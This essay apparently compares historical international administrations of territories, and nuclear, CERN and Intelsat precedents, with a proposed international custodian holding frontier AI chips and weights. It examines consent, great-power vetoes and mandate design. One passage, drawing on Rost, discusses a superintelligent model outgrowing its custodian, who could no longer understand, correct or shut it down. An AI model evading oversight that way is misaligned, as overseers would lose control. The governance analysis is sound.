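The territorial administrations governed people, whereas an AI custodian would hold chips and model weights. Renčelj repeats a common criticism that the East Timor mission governed autocratically and left little room for local realities. Lessons about popular discontent apply only weakly to a custodian with no population to govern. But inhabitants also helped decide how some missions would end. The people of the Saar voted on which country to join, and the East Timorese had voted for independence before the UN administration began. An AI body would have no inhabitants to consult, so its founders would have to find another way to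 decide who should receive the weights next.

People would still matter inside the custodian, because the engineers who ran a data centre before the handover would probably keep running it afterwards, much as Cambodian officials kept running their ministries. International administration also does not depend on having inhabitants. Renčelj finds it suitable for the Moon because an international body can administer a place without owning it, which fits the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national claims. The Moon is an easier case than AI, though, because it has no owner who would have to give it up.

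Most of the modern territories were also weak and poor, while frontier AI belongs to some of the strongest states and firms in the world. Chesterman reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. Google spent about $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory in 2021, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic research on AI. According to his earlier paper, the IAEA had a budget of about $700 million and some 2,500 staff.

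This difference counts heavily against a custodian at handover and whenever it has to enforce a decision. The Saar was valuable, but the League took it over just after Germany had lost a war. On the other hand, the United States and China have working courts, regulators and police, and could carry out a custodian's decisions if their governments wanted to. East Timor had no functioning state, and failures that came from poverty and ruined institutions are a poor guide to what would happen in California.

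Model weights can be copied, unlike land. When the Dutch left West New Guinea they no longer had it, but a company could hand over a model and keep a duplicate. The custodian could never be sure it held the only copy, and returning the weights to an owner who had secretly kept a copy would change nothing. Hatz reports a similar point from Sastry and colleagues, who studied the control of AI through chips. They write that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

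Smallpox is a closer parallel in this respect, because a laboratory can grow more virus from a small sample. After the disease was eradicated, laboratories destroyed all known stocks except those in the United States and Russia. Chesterman gives two reasons for the exception. The official one was that the stocks were held in the World Health Organization's reference laboratories, which had the most secure storage, and the unofficial one was deference to the realities of the Cold War. He uses the case to show how an international regime can accommodate powerful states. It also shows the limit on any promise about something that can multiply, since people could destroy only the stocks they knew about.

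Model weights can be copied, which allows a compromise that land does not. Poland and Germany could not both have Danzig, but two countries can both have a harmless model. If the model is dangerous, a second copy adds to the danger. Chips are more like land, because a chip in a custodian's building cannot also be in its former owner's. The territorial record therefore applies better to custody of chips than to custody of weights.

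Time is another difference. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to match a given model falls threefold each year. At that rate, developers at the end of a mission as long as East Timor's, about 31 months, could match a model from the mission's start with about one-seventeenth of the computation. Over the Saar's fifteen years, the factor would exceed 14 million. This is not a forecast, since nobody knows whether the trend could last that long, but it shows why an AI body could not work from limits fixed at its founding.

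The territorial model can also be set up faster. The Security Council created the East Timor mission three weeks after the Secretary-General proposed it, while the IAEA was founded four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a set of institutions modelled on nuclear ones, notes that the IAEA is 67 years old and predicts that governments will move towards an AI equivalent in steps. The Council can act faster when its permanent members agree, but a resolution alone does not put trained staff into data centres.

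Rapid progress might also make it easier for a custodian to release a particular model, since a model loses value as it falls behind the frontier, while land keeps its value. The custodian would first have to check that defences had improved, because a model's age doesn't reduce the harm it can do.

Frontier AI might become more powerful than the institution that controls it, which has no historical parallel. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Citizens have to be able to follow official reasons, judge the results and take power back. Rost sets out six conditions for acceptable authority: legitimacy, accountability, the ability of people to correct it or shut it down, freedom from domination, limited scope, and institutional resilience.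 A hypothetical superintelligence with limited powers of government fails four of them. Better institutions might repair two of these failures. The other two would require new political theory, because people could not understand the system's reasons or effectively contest its power. Rost also finds that safeguards that normally work independently would fail together.

Rost's superintelligence governs people, whereas a custodian would keep its model under guard. The two situations become more alike if the custodian comes to rely on the model's advice, for instance about whether the model is safe. An overseer normally has to understand its agent well enough to judge the agent's work, but here the model would understand the custodian better than the custodian understood it. A legal power to shut the model down would be of little use if the custodian lacked the ability to exercise it. The people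 of the Saar greatly outnumbered the League's commissioners, but the commissioners could understand what the people wanted.

This possibility counts fully against a custodian holding the model, but equally against a company or government holding it. It is a reason to doubt that anyone should build such a system yet, but it does little to settle who should hold one.

### From resemblance to prediction

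Even where a territorial administration and an AI body share a feature, a difference between them could matter more. Historical comparison generally has this problem. Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, points out that history provides no counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that early nuclear history is a single case.

The claim that the record predicts how an AI body would fare is therefore too strong, but Hatz offers a more modest use for such comparisons. She finds that the nuclear analogy has supplied concepts for thinking about strategy, warnings about what will not work, and precedents that make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. None of these requires the two fields to be closely alike. Finding that a policy worked for nuclear weapons but does not suit AI is also useful.

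Whether a lesson from territories applies to AI depends partly on whether the AI case is easier or harder. A failure carries over when an AI body would face a harder version of the same obstacle. South Africa kept the UN out of Namibia, and the United States and China are far stronger than South Africa was then, so an attempt to take their chips without consent would almost certainly go worse.

Drawing lessons from successes requires more care. The UN could leave West New Guinea after seven months because the Netherlands and Indonesia had already agreed who would receive it. A similar timetable for an AI body would be unrealistic unless its members had also agreed who would get the models. Whether an administration succeeded also depends on whose interests count. Renčelj notes that the West Papuans never got the genuine vote on their future that was meant to follow the transfer. A failure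 caused by something AI lacks, such as a resentful population, is little evidence for or against international control of AI.

### Nuclear inspection, CERN and Intelsat

Each of the better-known analogies is useful for a different part of the problem. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of institutional case studies, recommends focusing more on what functions AI governance needs than on which institution it most resembles. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that people list institutional models for AI but seldom examine whether they fit. It predicts that several overlapping bodies will emerge instead of one.

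The most useful lessons from nuclear history are about inspection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the non-proliferation treaty and the IAEA among the clearest precedents for AI, because they combine binding commitments with technical checks. Many of the works Hatz reviews object that software is harder to track than uranium, that AI develops faster than institutions respond, that private firms lead the field, and that governments don't share a view of the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Baker, whose work she also reviews, replies that verification could be manageable if inspectors focused on chips.

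Nuclear history offers much less evidence about custody. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body ownership of dangerous nuclear materials and plants, but it never took effect. The plan can help explain why states refuse custody, but the territorial administrations, unlike the plan, can also show how a custodian manages a hostile workforce or shuts itself down.

CERN, a laboratory that European states fund together, is a precedent for sharing the cost, staff and site of a large research project. But CERN publishes its results and does no military work, so its members have not had to guard a dangerous product from one another. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) considers both CERN and the Manhattan Project incomplete models, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than science or war.

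Intelsat is the best evidence that a dominant state will sometimes share control of a valuable technology. The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union and did not want the telephone company AT&T to have a monopoly. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States held 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions also needed votes worth 12.5 per cent from other members. The United States had promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40 per cent. They also provided for COMSAT, an American company, to give up managing the system.

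Forethought acknowledges that AGI would have greater military importance than satellites did, which would make governments less willing to share it. But it thinks AGI's larger benefits, and American dependence on allies to make chips, could help an agreement. It leaves open how members would enforce their commitments or stop dangerous technology from spreading.

Intelsat is a weaker precedent for taking over something that already exists. Its first satellite was launched in 1965, after the founding agreement, so the members built the network together. The American government prevented AT&T from building a rival system but did not have to seize a working one. Frontier AI companies already have their models and chips. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving these with the companies, which would have shareholders from many countries, stronger corporate governance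 and less risk of expropriation. It argues that this would be more practical than the Intelsat model if AGI arrives soon. Part of the appeal is that no owner would have to agree to a handover.

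## Consent: whether those in possession agree to hand over

An international body can govern only what it takes by force or is given, and territorial administrations have rarely had enough force to take anything from a determined opponent. Consent here means that whoever holds the territory or asset agrees to the body's authority. This is separate from approval by the great powers or the UN. For example, the General Assembly's vote was not enough to get the UN into Namibia.

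Consent is free when the holder could refuse without serious consequences and agrees because it prefers the outcome. Clear examples are hard to find among the territories. Even the Netherlands gave up West New Guinea while Indonesia was dropping paratroopers there and the United States was pressing it to settle.

Consent under pressure is much more common. Yugoslavia accepted an international administration in Kosovo in June 1999, after eleven weeks of NATO bombing. The pressure on Indonesia was largely economic. It agreed to let foreign troops into East Timor that September, after the United States had cut military ties and international lenders had threatened to withhold money. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an agreement is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter, but the states that drafted the convention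 declined to extend the article to economic pressure.

A holder can also consent in name only, by signing an agreement and then keeping what it promised to give up. The Khmer Rouge, one of the four Cambodian factions that signed the Paris agreements, refused to disarm and boycotted the election. In May 1992 its soldiers stopped Yasushi Akashi, the head of the UN mission, at a bamboo pole across a road, and he turned back.

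Akashi's mission had about 16,000 troops but chose not to fight. Even when the Security Council authorises force, it relies on troops lent by member states, and few states will accept heavy casualties to win a town for another government. A mission also depends on local people for things that soldiers cannot compel for long, such as running the power stations or telling the police who fired a shot. The UN held the Cambodian election anyway, because the Khmer Rouge controlled only a small part of the country. A mission can survive if a minor party consents only in name, but probably not if the party holding most of the territory does so.

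### Eastern Slavonia, 1996–1998

Consent held best in Eastern Slavonia, a region of Croatia along the Danube that covers about 2,600 square kilometres and had some 190,000 inhabitants before the war. Serb forces took it in 1991 and drove out most of the Croats. In 1995 the Croatian army retook nearly all the other Serb-held land in the country in two offensives, and well over 100,000 Serbs fled. Croatian officers talked informally about taking Eastern Slavonia too.

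Several things held them back. The region bordered Serbia, and foreign governments feared that an attack would bring in the Serbian army. The American government wanted peace in Bosnia before the 1996 presidential election and needed help from Croatia, which had made the return of the region its main condition for joining the peace talks at Dayton.

On 12 November 1995 the Croatian government and local Serb leaders signed the fourteen-point Erdut Agreement. They asked the Security Council to set up a transitional administration for twelve months, with up to twelve more if either side requested it. The region would be demilitarized within 30 days of the international force's deployment. Refugees could return and recover their property. The administration would hold local elections at least 30 days before it left, and the Serbs could then form a joint council of the municipalities where they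 were a majority.

Croatia stood to gain the territory without a battle, a war with Serbia or a quarrel with the United States. The short deadline mattered to Croatia because it feared that the UN would freeze the front line indefinitely, as many Croats believed earlier peacekeepers had done. The Serbs gained time, foreign protection and written guarantees. They feared revenge, prosecution and the loss of their homes, but refusing would probably have led to another Croatian offensive. They could not count on Belgrade, which had let the other Serb-held areas fall.

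The Serb leaders therefore consented under pressure, and they had not told the population that the region would become part of Croatia. Peter Galbraith, the American ambassador, held meetings in three towns to tell people himself, and added that they had the right to stay.

The Security Council created the mission unanimously on 15 January 1996. The Secretary-General had proposed 9,300 soldiers, but the Council allowed 5,000. At full strength the mission had 4,849 soldiers, or nearly two per square kilometre, about three times the density the Council later authorised for East Timor. It also had 99 military observers and 401 police. The force included Jordanian and Pakistani mechanised battalions and Ukrainian helicopter gunships, and the Council authorised member states to defend it from the air. Jacques Paul Klein, an American, headed both the force and the civilian administration, whose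 tasks included policing, prisons, public services and elections.

The Council's mandate included a test of consent. Two weeks after the demilitarisation deadline, the Council would review whether the parties were willing to carry out the agreement, and it would reconsider the mission if they were not. The Serb forces had disbanded or withdrawn on schedule by 20 June 1996. The handover was tensest at the Đeletovci oil fields, held by a Serb paramilitary group called the Scorpions, but the mission took them over mostly without violence.

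After that, Klein's staff had to keep winning consent on small matters. The local police resisted giving up their Yugoslav symbols, so the mission bought uniforms with no state insignia. Croatia eventually agreed to pay the officers' salaries, partly because doing so demonstrated its sovereignty. But it would not pay in Yugoslav dinars, and the officers did not want Croatian kuna, so the two sides settled on German marks. A Croat and a Serb shared each senior police post.

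Elections took place in April 1997, and a new Serb party won majorities in 11 of the region's 28 municipalities. Croatia resumed full control on 15 January 1998, when the two-year limit set at Erdut expired. A group of 180 UN police monitors stayed.

The mission completed the handover that both sides had signed, and without a war, but it fell well short of restoring the mixed region that the agreement had promised. Tens of thousands of Serbs left during or soon after the mission, mostly for Serbia. Many were refugees from other parts of Croatia living in the houses of expelled Croats, so some would have had to move under any settlement that let the owners return. Others feared reprisals or saw no prospect of work.

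The agreement probably lasted because both sides remained under pressure to keep it. Throughout the two years, the Serbs would still have faced the Croatian army if they had rejected the UN, and Croatia would still have suffered heavily if it had attacked a region due to return to it within months.

### The Board of Peace in Gaza

In Gaza the parties have each accepted parts of an administration and blocked or delayed the rest. A ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed the territory, took effect in October 2025 under an American plan. In November the Security Council endorsed the plan in Resolution 2803, with Russia and China abstaining. The resolution gave the transitional administration to a new Board of Peace and authorised an International Stabilization Force. The force's mandate includes helping to secure the borders, protecting civilians and aid operations,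 and training Palestinian police, according to Xinhua's *Gaza stabilization force to deploy 500 troops in 60 days, commander says* (2026).

The administrations of Kosovo and East Timor were parts of the UN, whereas the Board, which President Trump chairs, is a separate body with its own legal personality. The Board's charter does not limit it to Gaza, which has raised fears that Trump wants it to rival the UN, as Free Malaysia Today's *Gaza peace board eyes next steps after Israel OKs 'pilot' force* (2026) noted.

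Janelle Diller, a research fellow at the Geneva Graduate Institute, argues in The Global's *Co-regulation or Outsourcing?* (2026) that the Council attached too few safeguards when it handed over the task. She finds the Board's status seriously uncertain in both international and American law, which makes it unclear who would answer for any harm it did. She thinks both the states acting through the Board and the UN could be responsible.

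Nickolay Mladenov, a Bulgarian diplomat, represents the Board in Gaza's affairs. Under him a committee of Palestinian technocrats, the National Committee for the Administration of Gaza, is supposed to run daily government. The Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, could take over once it had completed reforms, according to Malvisi (2026), in *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?*

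On 31 July 2026 the Board published a fifteen-point roadmap, whose text appears in ABC News' *Read the full text of the deal for Hamas to disarm* (2026). It puts the main steps in this order:

1. Israel meets its remaining ceasefire commitments, including an end to military operations, and the Palestinian factions end theirs.
2. The Palestinian committee enters Gaza and takes over civil government, policing and the police's weapons.
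3. The stabilisation force deploys.
4. The committee starts to collect heavy weapons and close tunnels and arms factories, while Israel withdraws in phases.

Representatives of the Board, the force and the states guaranteeing the deal would have to verify each phase before the next began. No weapons would go to Israel. The detailed timetable was due within 14 days of approval by "all parties".

Gulf Times' *Hamas agrees to disarm under Trump roadmap* (2026) reported that Hamas accepted the roadmap and described its terms as concessions for Gaza's people. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu rejected it in August and insisted that Israel would not withdraw until Hamas had fully disarmed, according to Xinhua's *Hamas reaffirms commitment to roadmap for 2nd phase of Gaza ceasefire agreement* (2026). The 14 days never began because Israel did not approve the roadmap.

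By early December 2026 the committee was still outside Gaza and Hamas had not begun to give up its heavy weapons. On 29 November Israel's security cabinet approved a limited pilot deployment of the force, and four days later its American commander, Major General Jasper Jeffers, announced that up to 500 personnel would enter within 60 days. *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* (Cornwell, 2026) reports that they would go to an area under Israeli military control. Israeli forces occupy roughly 60 per cent of Gaza. In *US-led military coalition is deploying to Gaza, Army general says* (Slayton, 2026), Jeffers says the first two months will be spent on basics such as a temporary base in Rafah, and gives no date for starting demilitarisation.

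Even the force's membership was unclear. Jeffers listed the United States, Morocco, Kosovo and Albania, while Israel's foreign minister said the troops would come from Morocco and Uganda.

Each side blames the other for the delay. In September a Hamas spokesman said the movement had taken every required step. He blamed Israel for refusing to abide by the agreement and the Board for being unable to make Israel comply, according to Xinhua's *Hamas says ready to implement roadmap agreed with "Board of Peace"* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026), Netanyahu says that Hamas is in "blatant violation of its commitments" and must disarm immediately, and that Israel's continuing strikes protect its security.

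Israeli officials have also objected to the force itself. The Jerusalem Post's *US presses Israel to advance Gaza reconstruction before Hamas disarmament* reported that defence officials warned in July that the force could restrict the army's operations and strengthen Hamas. In September two ministers complained that the roadmap would subject bodies working in Gaza to Palestinian law. Although the Council's mandate is much broader, an Israeli official said when the cabinet approved the pilot that the troops would only oversee Hamas's disarmament and would not monitor the Israeli army, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace seeks to accelerate Gaza plan*.

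The Board's officials have emphasized different causes for the delay in disarmament. The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework* reports that Josh Gruenbaum, a senior adviser to the Board, told Israelis who wondered why disarmament had not begun to "ask their own government". Mladenov told the Security Council on 30 November that both sides were to blame.

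As Hamas claims, the roadmap's text puts the handover of heavy weapons after the committee's entry and the force's deployment, both of which Israel can block. But Israel never accepted that order, and Hamas's promise remains untested. The Khmer Rouge also signed an agreement to disarm, and its consent proved nominal. Hamas's consent would prove nominal too if it kept its rockets after the committee went in.

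At Erdut both sides signed an agreement that the foreign force would arrive first and disarmament would follow within 30 days. In Gaza the stronger side wants disarmament first, and the weaker side will not give up its weapons without a withdrawal. The Council authorised the force more than a year ago, but none of its troops has yet deployed in Gaza. After months of pressure from the United States, its most important ally, Israel permitted only 500 troops, on land it already controlled.

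### What could make the owners of frontier AI agree

In the territories, strong outside powers usually obtained consent from weaker parties. With frontier AI, the parties in possession are the United States, China and their companies, and most of the states that want a say are weaker. MacAskill's note for Forethought lists inducements and threats that might still bring the United States into his "Intelsat for AGI", though he acknowledges that many of them look unlikely today.

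One inducement is that the cost would be shared. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the project's equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Later investors could buy 23 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent would go to countries that complied with the project's rules. If those countries paid nothing and the other shareholders covered that 10 per cent in proportion to their holdings, the United States would pay about 58 per cent of the cost for 52 per cent of the equity.

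MacAskill also wants training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. At three times the size, the American share would cost about 1.7 times as much as the smaller run the United States could have done alone. The project would therefore offer the United States a bigger lead but save it no money. American companies now pay for training runs themselves, so cost alone gives Washington little reason to share control.

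Chip supply gives the other founders more leverage. They could promise the United States priority access to advanced chips, or threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and supply China instead. But ASML's machines contain American components, so Washington could retaliate, and an embargo would not stop the chips already running in American data centres. MacAskill also leaves Taiwan, and with it TSMC, out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, so the founders would not control the most important part of the supply chain.

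Fear of China could either persuade the United States to share control of its models or deter it from doing so. By pooling resources with allies, the United States might get far enough ahead of China to slow down at dangerous moments. But it might keep its models to itself because, as MacAskill concedes, every extra member of a joint project gives spies another way in. He suggests that the allies could threaten to build their own "Airbus for AGI", cut corners on safety, or sell model weights to China. But the allies have little computing capacity, and MacAskill thinks they could build a serious rival only if AGI takes longer to arrive. Threatening to sell weights to China would also make them look like poor partners for a secret project.

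The proposal includes other forms of pressure, each with a weakness:

- Allies could offer their researchers or forbid them to work on American projects. But researchers can emigrate, and they would matter less if AI came to do most of the research.
- Allies could close their markets to American AI. Their own businesses would then lose access to the best models while competitors elsewhere kept it.
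- An international project would reduce the risk of any one actor gaining too much power. That might appeal to American voters, but the leaders who would have to sign are the people whose power it would limit.
- Some states could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. Croatia's threat was credible because its army had just won two offensives against a weaker opponent, whereas a state that attacked the United States would face a nuclear power.

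How well this works depends on how close American leaders think AGI is. MacAskill describes one scenario in which they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and another in which they take seriously an "intelligence explosion," where AI rapidly improves AI. In the second, other countries might fear losing all power and take risks they would never take now. He thinks this scenario is less likely than the first, but would make an international project more likely.

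A shock such as a sudden leap in AI would also make the models more valuable and strengthen their owner, whereas the Serbs of Eastern Slavonia signed after a shock that had weakened them. A serious accident might be more likely to produce consent, because it would make sole possession look dangerous as well as profitable. Even then, an owner could tighten its own controls rather than share them.

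MacAskill's proposal offers China less. He assumes the United States would reject China as a founder but invite it to join later. If China stayed outside and complied with the rules, it would get the same terms as any other complying country, including a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Half of the equity set aside for these countries would be divided equally and half by population, so China's share would be just under 1 per cent of the whole project. In return, China could train frontier models only with permission from an organisation in which the United States had most of the votes. If the Chinese government believed AGI was near, it would have little reason to accept these terms, and otherwise it would see little urgency in doing so.

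The companies would have to cooperate too. MacAskill proposes offering them development contracts, larger training runs and non-voting shares. But the project would own the resulting models, and it might give the contract to a single company, leaving the others unable to compete at the frontier. The US government could compel American firms to comply without their engineers' agreement, much as the Serb leaders signed for a population they had not informed. It would still need the engineers to stay and to hand over every copy of the firms' models.

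MacAskill's best answer to these objections is that the United States would give up control over only a few major decisions under his terms, so the threats might not need to be very credible. But this also limits how much everyone else would gain from its consent. Terms that constrained the United States more would be more useful to the other members, but it would be much less likely to sign them.

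## Great-power vetoes: who can block the start, the work and the end

Even if an owner agrees to hand something over, a powerful third state may be able to stop the custodian from operating. Each permanent member of the Security Council can veto the creation of an international body, the decisions it needs while it works, and the decision to close it. A veto leaves the existing arrangement in place, so its effect depends on when it is used.

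### Trieste: blocking the start

In January 1947 the Security Council agreed to guarantee the Free Territory of Trieste, and a peace treaty with Italy legally created the territory that September. The Council was to consult Italy and Yugoslavia and then appoint a governor for a five-year term. He could not be a citizen of either country or of the territory. Until he arrived, British and American troops would run the northern zone, which included the city, and Yugoslav troops would run the southern one.

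An appointment needed the support of both the Soviet Union and the Western powers, and they discussed candidates through 1947 without agreeing. In March 1948, a month before an Italian election that the communists seemed able to win, the United States, Britain and France announced that they wanted the whole territory returned to Italy. After that, the three had little reason to appoint anybody. The Soviet Union asked the Council in 1949 to choose a Swiss colonel, Hermann Flückiger, but the Western members would not vote for him. In 1954 Italy and Yugoslavia divided the territory between them.

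The Council had already approved the Free Territory, but a great power could still prevent its creation by blocking an appointment. Similarly, the United States refused from 2017 to let the World Trade Organization appoint new judges to its appeals body, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear a case.

Deadlock over Trieste left the armies already there in control. If the members of an AI body could not agree on a director, the companies would likewise keep control of their models. The founders could avoid this by naming someone to make the appointment if the members missed a deadline. The Dayton agreement did so for Brčko, the Bosnian district that both sides claimed. Each side chose one arbitrator, and when they could not agree on a third, the president of the International Court of Justice appointed him.

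### Blocking the work

The most familiar veto is the one over decisions. In February 2012, thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for a draft resolution that condemned human rights violations by the Syrian authorities and endorsed an Arab League plan to end the war. The resolution failed because Russia and China voted against it, as *Am I My Brother's Keeper?* (2015) recounts.

A permanent member can also block action over its own conduct. Peters notes in *The war in Ukraine and the curtailment of the veto* that Russia repeatedly vetoed draft resolutions about its military activities in Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but that duty does not cover enforcement under Chapter VII, and the Council has seldom applied it in recent decades.

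Territorial administrations mostly avoided this problem because the Council delegated the work. The UN's representatives in Kosovo and East Timor could enact a tax law without a vote by the Council's fifteen members. In Brčko, the parties agreed that the presiding arbitrator could decide alone if the three arbitrators failed to reach a majority, and he eventually did.

The Allied occupations of Germany and Austria after 1945 show how much a voting rule can matter, although they were not international administrations. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union governed Germany through a council whose decisions had to be unanimous. France blocked plans for central German departments within months, and the Soviet delegation walked out in March 1948. The four powers began with a similar rule in Austria, but in June 1946 they agreed that ordinary Austrian laws would take effect after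 31 days unless all four objected, so a single power could no longer stop one. Austria's elected government kept functioning until the occupation ended in 1955. Austria also already had a single government that all four powers recognised, while Germany had none, so the voting rule does not explain the whole difference.

### Kosovo: blocking the end

Resolution 1244 created the Kosovo mission on 10 June 1999, with fourteen votes in favour and China abstaining. The mission would run for twelve months and "continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Western governments had a recent reason to avoid regular renewals, because in February China had vetoed the extension of a UN force in neighbouring Macedonia, a month after Macedonia recognised Taiwan. Under Resolution 1244, neither China nor Russia could end the Kosovo mission by vetoing a renewal, but either could veto a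 decision to end it.

The American international lawyer David Caron had described this problem in 1993 and called it the "reverse veto". All five permanent members of the Council have to accept a measure before it can start, but if it has no end date, any one of them can later veto a decision to end it, even if the other fourteen Council members want it to stop.

The economic sanctions the Council imposed on Iraq in August 1990 were the leading example of a measure that a veto could keep in place. France, Russia and China came to favour easing them, but the United States and Britain could block their removal, and most of them lasted until May 2003. Caron proposed that the Council include, in the resolution creating a measure, an easier voting rule for ending it.

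The reverse veto became important in Kosovo in 2007. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, had spent the previous year leading UN talks on the territory's future. Serbia offered autonomy, and Kosovo's Albanian leaders insisted on independence. Ahtisaari concluded that they would never agree, and in March 2007 he recommended independence under international supervision.

In May the United States and European members of the Council circulated a draft resolution that would have endorsed his plan, replaced Resolution 1244 and ended the UN administration after 120 days. The American ambassador said the draft had enough votes to pass unless Russia objected. But Russia would accept only a settlement that both Serbia and Kosovo's Albanians supported, which in effect gave Serbia a veto too. The sponsors rewrote the draft several times and gave up in July without a vote, so Russia never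 had to use its veto.

Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, but Resolution 1244 remained in force. The new government took over most of the UN mission's work, and a European Union mission took over much of its policing and judicial work. Russia had therefore preserved the mission's legal existence but not its power. The resolution still helped Serbia, because it treated Kosovo's status as unsettled and kept the subject before the Council.

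The mission was still in place in 2026. At a Council meeting in April, the American representative said there was no reason to treat Kosovo as though it were still 1999, according to Global Issues' *Kosovo mission head warns ‘mistrust’ threatens post-election stability* (2026). Kosovo's foreign minister called the mandate "completed", while Serbia's called the mission a "key guarantee of peace" and warned against reducing it. At a meeting in October, the United States asked for the mission to close, and Russia and China opposed this, according to Sufaj's report for a Kosovo news site, *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën* (2026). A Serbian report of the same meeting, *Sednica SB UN o Kosovu* (2026), adds that Russia wanted a stronger mission.

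The United States had supported the open-ended mandate in 1999 and could not end it 27 years later. Its best remaining option is to seek cuts to the mission's budget, which the General Assembly approves every year. No state has a veto there, so a majority could shrink the mission without closing it.

### Which error is likelier

A mandate can expire unless members renew it, or continue until they end it. The choice matters because members will sometimes fail to agree even on a sound proposal. If each of five permanent members independently backs a sound proposal with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all five agree is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

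Suppose a useful mission needs a new vote every year. Its chance of surviving three renewals is 0.59³, or about 21 per cent. An open-ended mission would survive all three years, because its opponents would not have the votes to close it. But once its task was done, any given vote to close it would have a 59 per cent chance of passing and a 41 per cent chance of leaving it running with nothing useful to do. Requiring renewal therefore lowers the risk that a mission will end too late but raises the risk that it will end too early.

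The table repeats the calculation for other voting rules, with the same probability of 0.9 for each member.

| Votes needed | A sound proposal passes | A useful mission survives three renewals | A finished mission survives a vote to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two members | 81% | 53% | 19% |
| All five of five | 59% | 21% | 41% |
| Any four of five | 92% | 77% | 8% |
| All nine of nine | 39% | 6% | 61% |

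Letting four of the five members decide makes both errors much less likely. This is the strongest argument for Caron's remedy, although an outvoted member would have to accept the result.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that votes are independent. If members tended to agree with one another, unanimity would be more common than 59 per cent. A member's votes also resemble its earlier votes. If the 41 per cent risk of deadlock were independent each year, a finished mission would have only a 7 per cent chance of surviving three annual votes to close it, which is hard to reconcile with the Kosovo mission's survival.

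Suppose instead that each member decides its position once, with a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent opponent. A useful mission then has a 59 per cent chance of surviving three renewals, or any number of them. A finished mission with an open-ended mandate has a 41 per cent chance of never closing. Lasting opposition therefore makes renewal less risky, and an open-ended mandate riskier, than the first calculation suggests.

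Each time a mission comes up for renewal, any permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to demand something else. In June 2002 the United States vetoed an extension of the UN police mission in Bosnia because it wanted its peacekeepers to be exempt from the new International Criminal Court. It did not object to the mission's work. The Council kept the mission running with short extensions and gave the United States a temporary exemption two weeks later.

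### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when the United States alone had nuclear weapons, it proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear facilities. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, worked out the basic plan that March. They doubted that inspectors could police nuclear plants owned by rival governments, so they proposed that an international authority own or manage everything that could readily lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. States could run safer activities under licence.

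Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen for the task, presented the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He added swift punishment for violators and said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The permanent members would keep their vetoes on other subjects. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

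Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. He refused any change to the veto. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the UN and expected an authority without a veto to serve the American-led majority.

The Commission endorsed the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have approved the Commission's plans. It could keep its veto over the authority's punishments because it could already veto the authority's creation. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

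Acheson thought Baruch's demand to abolish the veto was a mistake, because it would add little protection and give the Soviet Union an easy reason to reject the treaty. If a great power started building bombs in breach of the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a UN vote would not settle that for them.

The plan might well have failed even without the dispute over the veto. Stalin had ordered a bomb programme and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union, and the United States would have kept its bombs during the transition. But the dispute exposed a problem for any custodian. Threats of punishment are least credible against the strongest members, and those members can also prevent the custodian's creation.

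### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

In a note for Forethought, MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to a UN project, partly because it would be less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. The coalition would avoid deadlock mainly by giving the United States most of the votes. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies and individuals would have no vote. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders 15% and complying countries 10%, with the remaining 23% for sale.

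Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. They include releasing model weights, deploying a model, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty.

The United States might also be able to take these decisions alone. If companies bought the entire 23 per cent, only the other 77 per cent of equity would carry votes. The American 52 per cent would then hold 67.5 per cent of the votes (52/77), just above the two-thirds threshold.

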